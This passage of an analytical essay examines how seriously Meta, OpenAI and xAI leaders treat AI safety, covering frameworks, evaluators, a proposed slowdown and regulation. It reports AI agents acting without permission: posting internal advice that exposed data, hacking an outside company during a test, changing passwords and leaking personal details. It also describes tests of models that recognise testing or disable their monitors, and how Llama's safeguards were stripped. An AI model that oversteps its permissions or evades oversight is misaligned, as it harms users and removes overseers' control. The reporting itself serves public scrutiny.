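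Yann LeCun, who worked on AI at Meta for over a decade and shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, told the BBC in 2023 that some experts' fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous". Neither he nor Zuckerberg signed that year's statement on extinction, which Altman and Hinton both signed. Since one of the field's founders held this view, Zuckerberg could have sincerely disbelieved Hinton, though doing so was also convenient for Meta.

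Zuckerberg's tone changed as the technology improved. In a short public letter in July 2025, he wrote that AI systems had begun to improve themselves and that superintelligence was "now in sight". He said superintelligence would "raise novel safety concerns" and that Meta would need to be rigorous about reducing them, but he did not describe the concerns. Most of the letter is about giving everyone a "personal superintelligence" to help with their own goals.

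Zuckerberg returned to the subject in August 2026, in a 6,500-word essay. He stressed the danger that a few companies, institutions or governments might control advanced AI, according to Fortune (2026). The next month, he said in an interview that it was "quite dangerous" for laboratories to hold back their models, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*. He said people should decide what their AI works on, not "so-called experts sitting at a small number of labs".

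Zuckerberg therefore accepts that AI carries serious risks, but the one he talks about most is that too few people will control it, whereas Hinton fears that it will escape human control. Meta's rules on weapons and hacking show that Zuckerberg also has good reason to know about misuse. The charge that he understands the risks is fair for misuse and for the ordinary harms of Meta's products, but much weaker for extinction.

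### Why Meta gave its models away

For several years, Meta was the largest American company to release its best models with open weights. It gave the first Llama model to selected researchers in February 2023, and someone leaked it within about a week. That July, Meta released Llama 2 free for most commercial uses.

Zuckerberg argued for this policy partly on business grounds in a July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. Meta had suffered from depending on Apple's rules for phone apps, and he did not want it to depend on a rival's AI as well. Meta also gave up little by releasing Llama, because it made its money from advertising rather than from selling access to models.

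He also argued that open models are safer because more people can inspect them for faults, and because large institutions with many computers can use them to hold off smaller malicious groups. He wrote that secrecy would not keep models from China, because spies can steal something that fits on a thumb drive.

The main objection to open-weight models is that nobody can recall them after release. Users can also retrain them to remove their safeguards, and the developer can't detect this or revoke access. Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, raised this with Zuckerberg at a closed Senate meeting in September 2023. According to press accounts, Harris said his team had removed Llama 2's safeguards for $800 and got it to explain how to make a biological weapon. Zuckerberg replied that people could already find that information on the internet.

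That was a reasonable answer about Llama 2, but it gets weaker as models improve, because a good enough model can tell a beginner why an experiment has failed, which a textbook can't do. Zuckerberg's point about theft is also weaker than it looks, because a developer can at least make theft difficult, whereas releasing a model gives it to everyone at once.

In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted an old Llama model for military use. Meta replied that it had not authorized this and that the model was outdated, but the company had no way to stop the researchers.

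Zuckerberg had said he would stop releasing models openly if they became too dangerous, and in the July 2025 letter he wrote that Meta must be "careful about what we choose to open source". By then he had reorganized Meta's AI work under Alexandr Wang, a start-up founder he hired as chief AI officer. In April 2026 Meta released its most capable model, Muse Spark, without making the trained parameters public. Wang told Bloomberg that the model "triggered some high risk areas" early in training, especially in biology, according to Telecomlive's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy*.

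If that was the reason, Meta kept Muse Spark closed for safety even though this disappointed the developers who had built on Llama. But a closed model also keeps Meta's methods from its rivals and gives the company something to sell. Meta has not abandoned open models altogether. On the day of Zuckerberg's August essay, it announced Muse Glimmer, an open model that can run on a personal computer.

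### The 2025 Frontier AI Framework

Meta published its first safety framework on February 3, 2025, a week before the Paris summit, as it had promised in Seoul. In this *Frontier AI Framework*, Meta (2025) starts from catastrophes to prevent and works backwards to what a model would have to do to cause them. It lists six such outcomes:

- An AI system breaks into a large company's well-protected network without human help.
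- An AI system finds and exploits serious unknown flaws in popular software before anyone can fix them.
- Automated scams do widespread economic damage.
- People with little or moderate skill obtain known chemical or biological weapons of medium impact.
- Skilled people obtain biological weapons as harmful as the worst known ones.
- Skilled people develop new kinds of high-impact biological weapons.

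Meta lists an outcome only if it is plausible, catastrophic, impossible with existing tools, and either immediate or beyond repair. For each outcome, Meta wrote one or more "threat scenarios" describing who might cause it and how. In one, a small group with modest skills carries out complex laboratory procedures.

A model reaches the "critical" level if it would "uniquely enable" one of these scenarios and Meta can't reduce the risk enough for the planned use. Meta would then stop development and restrict access to a few experts. A model reaches the "high" level if it gives significant help towards a scenario without making it possible. Meta would keep such a model within a core research team and not release it until safeguards had reduced the risk to "moderate".

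The promise to stop was clear and matched the most demanding of the Seoul commitments, but the word "uniquely" weakens it. Meta defined the word to mean that the scenario would not happen without this particular model. If two companies each had a model that could guide someone to a biological weapon, neither model would be uniquely responsible, so neither company would have to stop under Meta's definition. This allowance is much like OpenAI's exception for dangers that competitors have already released.

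Meta could also lower a model from critical to "high" if it found a further obstacle between the model and a catastrophe. It would add that obstacle to its scenarios and repeat the assessment. This is logical, since a model that can't cause a catastrophe shouldn't count as critical, but it allows a company to change the test after its model has failed. Meta also set no numerical limits, saying that the science of testing was not yet good enough for them, and left the final decision to senior leaders.

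The 2025 framework has no category for AI that escapes human control, which is its biggest omission and the danger that worries Hinton most. Meta wrote that it wanted to concentrate on the most urgent outcomes rather than spread its effort across many "theoretical risks". That fits what Zuckerberg had been saying since 2017 and suggests he was not hiding a fear that AI could cause human extinction.

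### What Meta changed in 2026

Meta replaced the framework in April 2026 with Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which it described as "significantly updated and more rigorous" in Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). These are the main differences:

| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a model critical | It would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta can't reduce the risk enough | The same, or developing it further could "substantially contribute" to a scenario |
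| Response to a critical model | Stop development | "Develop with Mitigations" |
| What makes a model high-risk | It gives significant help towards a scenario | Its release could substantially contribute to a scenario |
| Response to a high-risk model | Do not release | "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Loss of human control | Not covered | Covered |
| Who approves a release | An unnamed leadership team | The chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk |

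Replacing "stop" with "develop" is less of a retreat in practice than it looks, though Meta did remove its plainest promise. Under the old rules, Meta could also resume work on a critical model, or release a high-risk one, once it had reduced the danger, and it still may not go ahead until it has put safeguards in place and checked that they work. The new rules should also cover more models, including some no more dangerous than a competitor's, because "substantially contribute" is a lower threshold than "uniquely enable".

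Meta also made its testing of open-weight models more realistic. It now assumes that attackers will retrain a released model, and promises to train the model on dangerous subjects before release to find out how capable it could become. This partly answers Harris's objection, although a later discovery could still reveal a danger that the tests missed.

The new section on loss of control covers the risk that Meta might lose the ability to judge a model before release or to monitor it in use. Testers first check whether a model has basic abilities, such as completing programming work that would take a professional two hours or more. If it does, they run harder tests, including tests of whether it can recognize that it is being tested and change its behavior, or disable the software that monitors it.

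Some of Meta's example thresholds are low. A model needs only 40% on MASK, the honesty test for which xAI also set a low bar. On a test of questions about biological weapons, it must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, but only 40% when users try common tricks to get around its safeguards. Meta says it may demand more of riskier models.

Wang is also in a difficult position, because he leads model development and can approve the models' release. Many companies separate those jobs so that nobody has to judge the safety of their own work.

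Meta soon applied the rules to Muse Spark 1.1. In its July 2026 safety report, Meta (2026) rated the model high-risk before safeguards and wrote that it had reduced the remaining risk to moderate or lower before release. It rated the model's loss-of-control abilities at the lowest level, even without safeguards. Less than a month later, Meta had to explain how one of its models had broken into another company's systems.

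### The chatbot guidelines

On August 14, 2025, the journalist Jeff Horwitz published Meta's internal rules for its chatbots in a Reuters investigation. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document, which ran to more than 200 pages. The rules allowed a chatbot to engage a child "in conversations that are romantic or sensual". One example allowed it to tell a shirtless eight-year-old that "every inch of you is a masterpiece". The rules did forbid describing children under 13 as sexually desirable. They also allowed chatbots to write false medical information if they labelled it as false, and to argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

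Meta confirmed the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples about children were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", and that such conversations should never have been allowed. Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. Two weeks later it said it would train its chatbots not to discuss romance, self-harm or suicide with teenagers. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it worked on a new version.

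The passages were probably not a simple error, because several departments had reviewed them. They concern a harm that any parent would recognize, and preventing it would have cost Meta little. But the number of reviewers is stronger evidence about the company's culture than about what Zuckerberg knew.

That April, Horwitz had written in the Wall Street Journal that Zuckerberg pushed staff to loosen the chatbots' restrictions. Employees recalled him saying that he had missed out on Snapchat and TikTok and would not miss out on this. Meta denied that he had resisted safeguards. In January 2026 Reuters reported on internal documents that New Mexico's attorney general had filed in court. According to the filing, Zuckerberg approved minors' access to AI companions even though safety staff had warned that the companions could have sexual conversations. Stone accused the state of picking out documents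 to give a false picture. The documents also recorded Zuckerberg's view that the companions should not have explicit conversations with younger teenagers.

Together, these details support the charge more strongly than anything in Meta's safety frameworks. If the filing is accurate, staff told Meta about a specific danger to children, and Zuckerberg chose a less cautious course than they wanted. The remark about Snapchat and TikTok suggests that fear of missing the next popular product motivated him at least as much as the income from this one.

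### Security incidents in 2026

Meta's AI tools caused several security failures in 2026 before the company launched its agent for the public. In March an engineer asked an in-house agent to analyze a colleague's technical question. The agent posted advice on an internal forum without asking permission, and the advice led to employees seeing sensitive data they weren't authorized to see, according to Ground News' *Cursor Beats Opus at 10x Less, Meta's Agent Goes Rogue*. Meta told The Verge that nobody had mishandled user data.

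In the next failure, outsiders exploited a flaw in an AI-assisted tool for recovering Instagram accounts and reset other people's passwords, according to ClaimDepot's *Meta Data Breach Impacts 20,225 U.S. Instagram Users* (2026). According to Meta's notice to the Maine Attorney General, the breach occurred on April 17 and Meta discovered it six weeks later, on May 31. Meta told state authorities five days after that.

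In early August Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another organization during a test of its hacking abilities. SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026) notes that Meta did not name the model. The Information identified it as Muse Spark 1.1, and one of the publication's sources said the model had changed the victim's internal systems, according to Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*.

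Meta blamed Irregular, the outside company running the test, for a mistake that had given the model internet access. According to The News, Irregular replied that this was the same fault Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier, and that the model had neither escaped from a sealed environment nor done anything sophisticated. That makes the incident less alarming than OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, but the model still attacked a real company when it had internet access.

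Critics focused on the lack of supervision. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, told Fortune she was "taken aback" by how long Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had taken to notice such behavior (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*). In a letter to Zuckerberg on August 7, Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned Meta's containment, its monitoring and how it decides to weaken safeguards for tests. Meta promised "a full retrospective once we have all the facts".

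Like OpenAI's failures in early summer, this is better evidence of carelessness than of indifference. Meta could also say that it had hired outside specialists to run the test. But the episode was a warning to Zuckerberg about what Meta's models might do without permission, in the same month he had to decide whether to release an agent built on them.

### How long Meta delayed Muse

Muse is a consumer AI agent that sends emails, books travel, fills in forms and shops for its user. It runs on the Muse Spark models. The idea took shape after November 2025, when an Austrian programmer, Peter Steinberger, released OpenClaw, a free agent that can operate a computer. Meta's AI leaders were soon using it at home, and they saw how it could go wrong. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, had to run to her computer to stop an agent from deleting her email.

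A New York Times investigation published on October 9, 2026, gives the fullest account of the delay, and 凤凰网's *Meta发布AI智能体Muse* (2026) summarizes it in Chinese. Vishal Shah, a Meta vice-president, told the newspaper that a version of Muse was ready for release around the time Muse Spark came out in April. Meta then spent months making the agent's security features reliable. It launched Muse on September 8, so the delay lasted about five months at most.

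Meta had reason to delay Muse, because when employees tried it, it sometimes disobeyed instructions or led them to buy from fraudulent websites. Meta has said more about the protections it built than about which of these faults it fixed. Ortutay (2026) explains in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* that each user's agent and data sit on a separate virtual machine, a walled-off computer simulated in software. At first Meta offered Muse only to adults in the United States. Zuckerberg also recruited Moxie Marlinspike, the founder of the encrypted messaging service Signal, to build a more private version of the virtual machine, but Meta had not finished it when Muse went on sale.

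A week after the launch, Zuckerberg cited the delay as proof that companies can slow down on their own, because customers will reject AI they can't trust. "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would," he wrote, according to Business Times' *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months* (2026). He called outside testing "industry best practice" and said that Meta's AI division already used it "in several areas". He did not say that any independent evaluator had tested Muse itself. Testing Muse is different from testing the model underneath, because an agent with access to someone's email and passwords can do harm that a test of the model's knowledge won't reveal.

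Meta's decision to hold back a finished product for months is the best evidence in Zuckerberg's favor. It is a costly safety step, and nobody has suggested that a scandal or a regulator forced Meta to take it. A company would also have purely commercial reasons to delay a product that buys things from scammers, but many companies would have released Muse in April as an experiment and corrected it later.

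### Why Zuckerberg ended the delay

The New York Times also reported that the wait ended because of competition from Instinct, a start-up with 14 employees whose agent was quickly becoming popular. In August Zuckerberg called in Wang and Nat Friedman, who leads Meta's AI products, to discuss the start-up. According to three people who knew about the meeting, Zuckerberg feared losing ground and said that Meta could release Muse despite the risks. Two of them said that Wang and Friedman knew about safety problems in recent tests. In one test, Muse had changed a user's password without permission.

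A Meta spokesman denied that pressure from Instinct had led Zuckerberg to release Muse. He said Meta was proud of the work and had delayed the launch for months to get it right. Jornal 24 Horas' *Zuckerberg ignorou riscos de segurança para acelerar lançamento do Muse, diz jornal* (2026) also reports the denial. The allegation and Meta's account both include the delay and differ only on why it ended when it did.

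The sources are anonymous, and people who lose an argument inside a company often remember it unfavorably. But if they are right, this is the closest match to Hinton's charge in Meta's record, because Zuckerberg himself knew of a risk and, for the sake of competition, rejected the safer choice of waiting. Their account also fits the remark about Snapchat and TikTok that employees attributed to him.

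The episode supports the weak reading of the charge better than the strong one, because someone who cared nothing for safety would not have waited until August. Zuckerberg seems to have been willing to accept a delay for safety while Meta had no serious rival in personal agents, and much less willing once it did. The kind of risk he accepted also matters, because although a changed password can do real damage to the account's owner, Meta can correct the fault or switch the agent off.

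### What went wrong after the launch

People had downloaded Muse more than 6.6 million times by early October, and 1.8 million were using it every day. The New York Times found only a few safety problems at that point. Muse had given a user's home address to a seller on Facebook Marketplace without permission, and it had read someone's private text messages and then mentioned what was in them.

Meta employees also complained about Muse in posts to their colleagues, according to Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (November 18, 2026). Muse had sent them messages about a childcare request they had not made and products they had not ordered. One man used it for weather and tide reports for fishing. Earlier that month, it also told him he had $2,722.58 at one bank and $5,899.57 at another. He had never discussed banking with Muse and feared it was sending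 him another customer's details.

He may have been right, but language models also make up plausible figures, and Reuters found that Muse had made up information about purchases. A real balance would be much more serious than an invented one, because it would mean that the separation between users' data, the protection Meta had advertised most, had failed.

Another employee received a reminder from Muse to answer her sister's message on Signal. "This seems like an extreme privacy violation," she wrote, adding that she had not given Muse access to other apps. A colleague found that Muse could read notifications on Android phones by default. If Muse read the message this way, the fault lay in a setting that Meta chose and not in Signal's encryption, because a phone decrypts a message before displaying the notification. An agent is more useful when it can see everything on a phone, and fewer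 people would have agreed to that access if Meta had asked them first.

By then people had downloaded Muse more than 10 million times, and Meta was counting on it to help bring in billions of dollars from AI.

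## The September 2026 call to slow AI development

On September 12, 2026, four days after Meta launched Muse, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg all took a position within days, seven weeks before Hinton made his charge. Because they were answering the same proposal, their answers are easier to compare than most of what they have said about safety.

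### What Amodei proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks companies to improve their models' abilities more slowly, without stopping training. He wants them to take long enough to align each model and build its safeguards, and to let outside evaluators confirm that they have.

Two things had changed Amodei's mind since the summer. The first was that AI was doing more and more of the work of building the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. He feared that it could advance faster than people's ability to control the results. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He worried that within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents with the same faults but greater abilities could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and that the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

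Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when Musk signed the pause letter, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so researchers could have learned little from studying them for longer. He believes researchers would learn a lot from studying today's models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

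1. Each company gives independent evaluators ongoing access to its work, much like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
3. The United States and other democracies try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, despite the difficulty of checking that everyone complies.

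Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. In the November sequel *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for laws to enforce the plan but still rejected a full pause as neither feasible nor desirable.

Dave Karpf, who has criticized technology executives' manifestos for years, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he objects to letting the industry police itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

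### What evaluators inside a company could see

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research, a laboratory that studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because that problem arose much earlier in development. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), it adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as well as its models, so evaluators need to know whether the company monitors every use of a model and what staff do when they see something alarming. A model may also behave better when it recognizes a test.

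Under Amodei's plan, evaluators would report incidents, examine how a company trains its models, and check whether it follows its own safety rules. He compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. An evaluator with that access at OpenAI might have seen the June 27 alert and asked why staff were letting the test continue.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company had already given METR access to its most capable internal models, including the reasoning the models write out before they answer. A permanent team inside the company would learn more, because it could come across problems nobody had thought to show it.

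Anthropic announced on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR's team had started work. Anthropic gave the team's six members company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Even with this much access, evaluators cannot show the public everything they see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic removed that evidence because it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe most of the removed evidence in general terms.

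### How the three men answered

Altman answered on the day the essay came out. He promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Keeping that promise would be a safety step with a downside for OpenAI, since it would let outsiders find and publish the company's mistakes.

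Musk had also backed Amodei by September 16. An Associated Press story from that day, carried by ABC News as *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), listed Musk and Altman among the supporters. In October Musk added his own proposal that rival laboratories check one another's models before release.

Altman and Musk had other reasons to agree, and agreeing in principle committed them to little. If Anthropic was ahead, as Karpf wrote, a slowdown would give OpenAI and xAI a chance to catch up. Public pressure for regulation was also growing, and days before the essay a former Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*.

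Zuckerberg declined on September 15. He did not name Anthropic, but wrote that every laboratory had the responsibility, the incentive and the ability to train its models safely at its own pace. Meta's models also trailed the best, so Meta might have gained from a slowdown among the leaders. His refusal is some evidence that he believes what he wrote, although a slowdown could have delayed Meta's own plans.

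The three positions moved closer together on September 29, when OpenAI, xAI and Meta were among six companies that signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* reported that Musk and Zuckerberg attended and that Brockman represented OpenAI. Zuckerberg had refused a joint slowdown but did not object to outside scrutiny. He told the meeting that the companies had agreed to several layers of auditing and stressed the need for public confidence, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

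The accord did not commit anyone to slow down either. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

### Zuckerberg's case against a joint slowdown

Zuckerberg made five points in his post of September 15:

- "People won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them," so companies have a strong commercial reason to align their models. He expects trust and alignment to become the main things that set one agent apart from another.
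- Companies face "significant liability" if their models cause harm, which gives them another reason to prevent it.
- Each company can slow itself down when it needs to. His example was Meta's delay of Muse.
- Consulting independent evaluators is already good practice. Zuckerberg (2026) wrote that Meta did so in several areas and that "Other labs can just do this too."
- A company can make AI safer by using most of its computing power to serve people instead of racing toward recursive self-improvement. He said Meta had committed itself to this.

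If Zuckerberg is right, unsafe products lose money, so a sensible company rarely has to choose between money and safety. Hinton would then be accusing him of making a choice that rarely arises. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Huang made the same argument at a conference that day, calling the choice between speed and safe products a false one and saying that companies should otherwise "run as fast as they can".

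Amodei also thinks safety need not cost much. He told the same conference that companies were using perhaps 5% or 10% of the value that existing AI could provide, so they could keep finding uses for it even if AI stopped improving. But he thinks AI companies have to slow down together, because one that slows down alone may fall behind a rival. Zuckerberg thinks each company already has enough reason to be careful.

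Zuckerberg's argument is consistent with his August essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, where he says he does not understand why people who expect AI to make most of humanity irrelevant would rush to build it. That is a fair question for Altman and Musk, and Hinton's answer is money. But the same contradiction applies to Zuckerberg only if he secretly shares their fears.

The argument also has some evidence behind it, because the market does punish faults that annoy or rob customers. Meta held Muse back, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, over faults that customers would have noticed.

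### Harm to people who are not customers

The important words in Zuckerberg's first point are "with them", because an agent aligned with its user does what the user wants, and some users want to hurt other people. When Grok edited photographs of women to undress them, it did what its users asked. This harmed the women in the pictures, who could not protect themselves by switching to another product. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would also prefer a model that does what they ask.

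Other harms happen before a model has any customers. OpenAI never intended to sell the experimental model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so no buyer could have rejected it. Australia's Medicare system was not using the OpenAI agent that breached its portal.

Customers are also poor judges of rare or hidden faults. They can see when an agent has bought the wrong shoes, but they can't easily tell whether it would deceive them in one situation out of a million, or whether it behaves well only when it detects signs of a test. If two agents look equally safe, many customers will choose the cheaper or more useful one, so a company that spent more on safety will gain little from it.

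Zuckerberg could answer that his second point deals with this, because people who never bought the product can still sue. Several states have sued over Grok's images, and California has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The prospect of such lawsuits surely makes companies' lawyers more cautious.

But a victim must first work out who caused the harm. Hugging Face learned that its intruder was OpenAI's software because OpenAI told it. The developer of an open-weight model may not know who is using it, and can argue that the user is to blame, as Musk did about Grok's images. Lawsuits are also slow. Virginia and Oregon sued over Grok's images almost a year after the scandal began.

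### Damage larger than a company can pay for

Liability has another limit, because a company can't lose more in court than it has. The threat of a lawsuit therefore stops growing once the damage exceeds what the company could pay. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and Steven Shavell analyzed it in a 1986 paper of that name.

Suppose a company would earn an extra $3 billion by releasing a model now instead of after six more months of safety work. Releasing it early adds a 1% chance of a disaster costing $500 billion, of which the company could pay at most $100 billion.

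On average, the early release does $5 billion of harm (1% of $500 billion), which is more than it earns. But the company's own expected loss is only $1 billion (1% of $100 billion), leaving it $2 billion ahead. If it had to pay for all the harm, it would wait whenever the chance of disaster was above 0.6%. Because its liability stops at $100 billion, it has a financial reason to wait only if the chance is above 3%. Between 0.6% and 3%, a company that considers only its profits will take a risk that costs other people more than the company gains.

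A leader who cared about those people would count the other $400 billion anyway. Hinton's charge is about that choice, which Zuckerberg leaves out of his argument.

A disaster of the size in the example is plausible by the companies' own standards. Amodei's guess about a botnet is speculative and may be too gloomy, but OpenAI's framework also covers losses on that scale. Even a company as valuable as OpenAI might be unable to pay, because most of its value could vanish after a catastrophe, when victims needed the money. And no one could sue if AI killed everyone, as Hinton fears it might.

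Governments can narrow the gap, for instance by requiring companies to buy insurance, but Zuckerberg was arguing that the incentives are already strong enough without such rules. His argument works well for ordinary product faults but weakens as the harm grows, so it is weakest for the dangers that led Amodei to call for a slowdown.

Zuckerberg's own example of a company pacing itself is also doubtful. The New York Times' sources say he ended the Muse delay for fear of a competitor, which Meta denies. If the sources are right, Meta could slow down by itself only until someone else threatened to get ahead. Amodei's second step is meant for that situation.

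### What became of the promises

By early December, less than three months after the essay, OpenAI had done the most to keep its promises, but it had also promised the most.

| Promise | Who made it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bring in independent evaluators | Altman, September 12 | Kept: OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations |
| Give them employee-like access | Altman, September 12 | Not kept so far; OpenAI expects to deepen access later |
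| Support a slower pace | Altman, September | Partly kept: OpenAI paused training and shelved one model, then released another in November |
| Support a slower pace | Musk, September | No visible slowdown at xAI |
| Have rivals check models before release | Musk, October | Still a proposal |
| Work with outside auditors or evaluators | OpenAI, xAI and Meta, in the September 29 accord | OpenAI has named its evaluators; xAI's and Meta's progress is unclear |

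None of the companies has announced dropping a promise. The argument over whether OpenAI has quietly dropped one is about what "employee-like" means.

### OpenAI's evaluators

Ten days after Altman's promise, OpenAI published the areas it wanted outside assessors to examine and the principles it wanted them to follow. One principle was that assessors should give the company time to fix problems before publishing them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Security researchers often give companies this time, since publishing a flaw before it is fixed can help attackers.

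On November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named four organizations. Each has a different job:

- **Apollo Research** will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, under what Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "scoped rules of access". They will look for signs that models try to undermine the company's control of them, and whether OpenAI would notice.
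- **METR** will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within that run. A second METR study, of OpenAI's monitoring, has only preliminary agreement.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks from early December judging how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating.
- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, will help monitor and correct training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them.

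In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the evaluator Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

Transluce also may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, including the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face incident. It will, however, give its full findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee.

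If an OpenAI employee whom the company has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, NPR reported. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But OpenAI can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavorable, and Apollo can disclose that the company refused to confirm something.

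Those rules could discourage the employees evaluators most need to hear from. OpenAI researchers who saw three colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute about METR may not want the company to know they have approached Apollo. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

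OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce intends to return in early 2027 with broader access, but it and OpenAI have not settled the details.

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks people should welcome the program because the evaluators are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to admit them, but he concludes that it falls short of what Altman promised. OpenAI presented the program as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge.

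Mowshowitz is right on both counts. OpenAI has given outsiders more access than a company indifferent to safety probably would, but less than its chief executive said it would. Letting METR read Slack would cost almost nothing, so saving money is not an obvious reason for the shortfall. OpenAI may have been more worried about leaks of trade secrets or about lawsuits, as California sued the company on the day OpenAI announced the program. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, but so was Anthropic, which gave evaluators access on broader terms.

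### Musk's plan for rivals to check one another

xAI showed no sign of slowing down after Musk endorsed Amodei's call. Fortune reported on September 15 that Musk was living in a trailer to oversee the company's biggest expansion yet. Six days later xAI released Grok 4.7. Amodei had not asked companies to stop releasing models, so this does not strictly contradict Musk's support. But it is hard to name anything that xAI did differently because of it.

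His October proposal is more interesting because rival laboratories have the skill to test a frontier model and a strong reason to look hard for faults. OpenAI and Anthropic did something similar in 2025, testing each other's models and publishing the results, but those models were already on sale.

Checking before release would be harder, because a competitor could exaggerate a fault to delay a product or use the test to learn how the model works. Two companies might also agree to test each other leniently. A check just before release would also miss what happens during training, which is when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Apollo Research makes the same argument about all late testing.

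xAI has mostly relied on its own tests and on evaluators it does not name, so an inspection by OpenAI or Anthropic would be a real change. Musk could offer Grok 5 to a rival or to METR for inspection before its release, without waiting for an industry agreement. As far as is publicly known, he had not done so by early December.

### What Meta did

Zuckerberg promised less than Altman or Musk, so there is less to hold him to. It is unclear which outside evaluators Meta uses, what they can see, or whether the accord led Meta to give them more access.

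Zuckerberg's commitment on computing power is also hard to check. He did not say how large a "significant majority" is or how Meta decides whether a project serves people or speeds up recursive self-improvement. Meta has so much computing power that even a small share would support a great deal of AI research, and better models help with both serving people and recursive self-improvement.

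## What the three companies did about AI laws

Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg can each say that they would be more careful if their rivals were too. They would lose that excuse under a law that binds every company at once. If competition is the only thing stopping a company from being more careful, it should welcome a sound law. But a company can want regulation and still dislike a badly written bill, so its reasons matter as much as its position.

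| Law or proposal | OpenAI | Musk and xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Opposed | Musk supported it | Opposed |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Resisted it, then asked in 2026 for a tougher version | No known position | Called it a positive step once it was law |
| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | Supported the final version | No known position | Helped found a group that opposed it |
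| EU code of practice, 2025 | Signed | Signed the safety chapter only | Refused |
| Federal rules proposed in 2026 | Asked for mandatory rules after the summer's incidents | No clear position on the main bills | Zuckerberg raised objections to a new regulator |

### SB 1047

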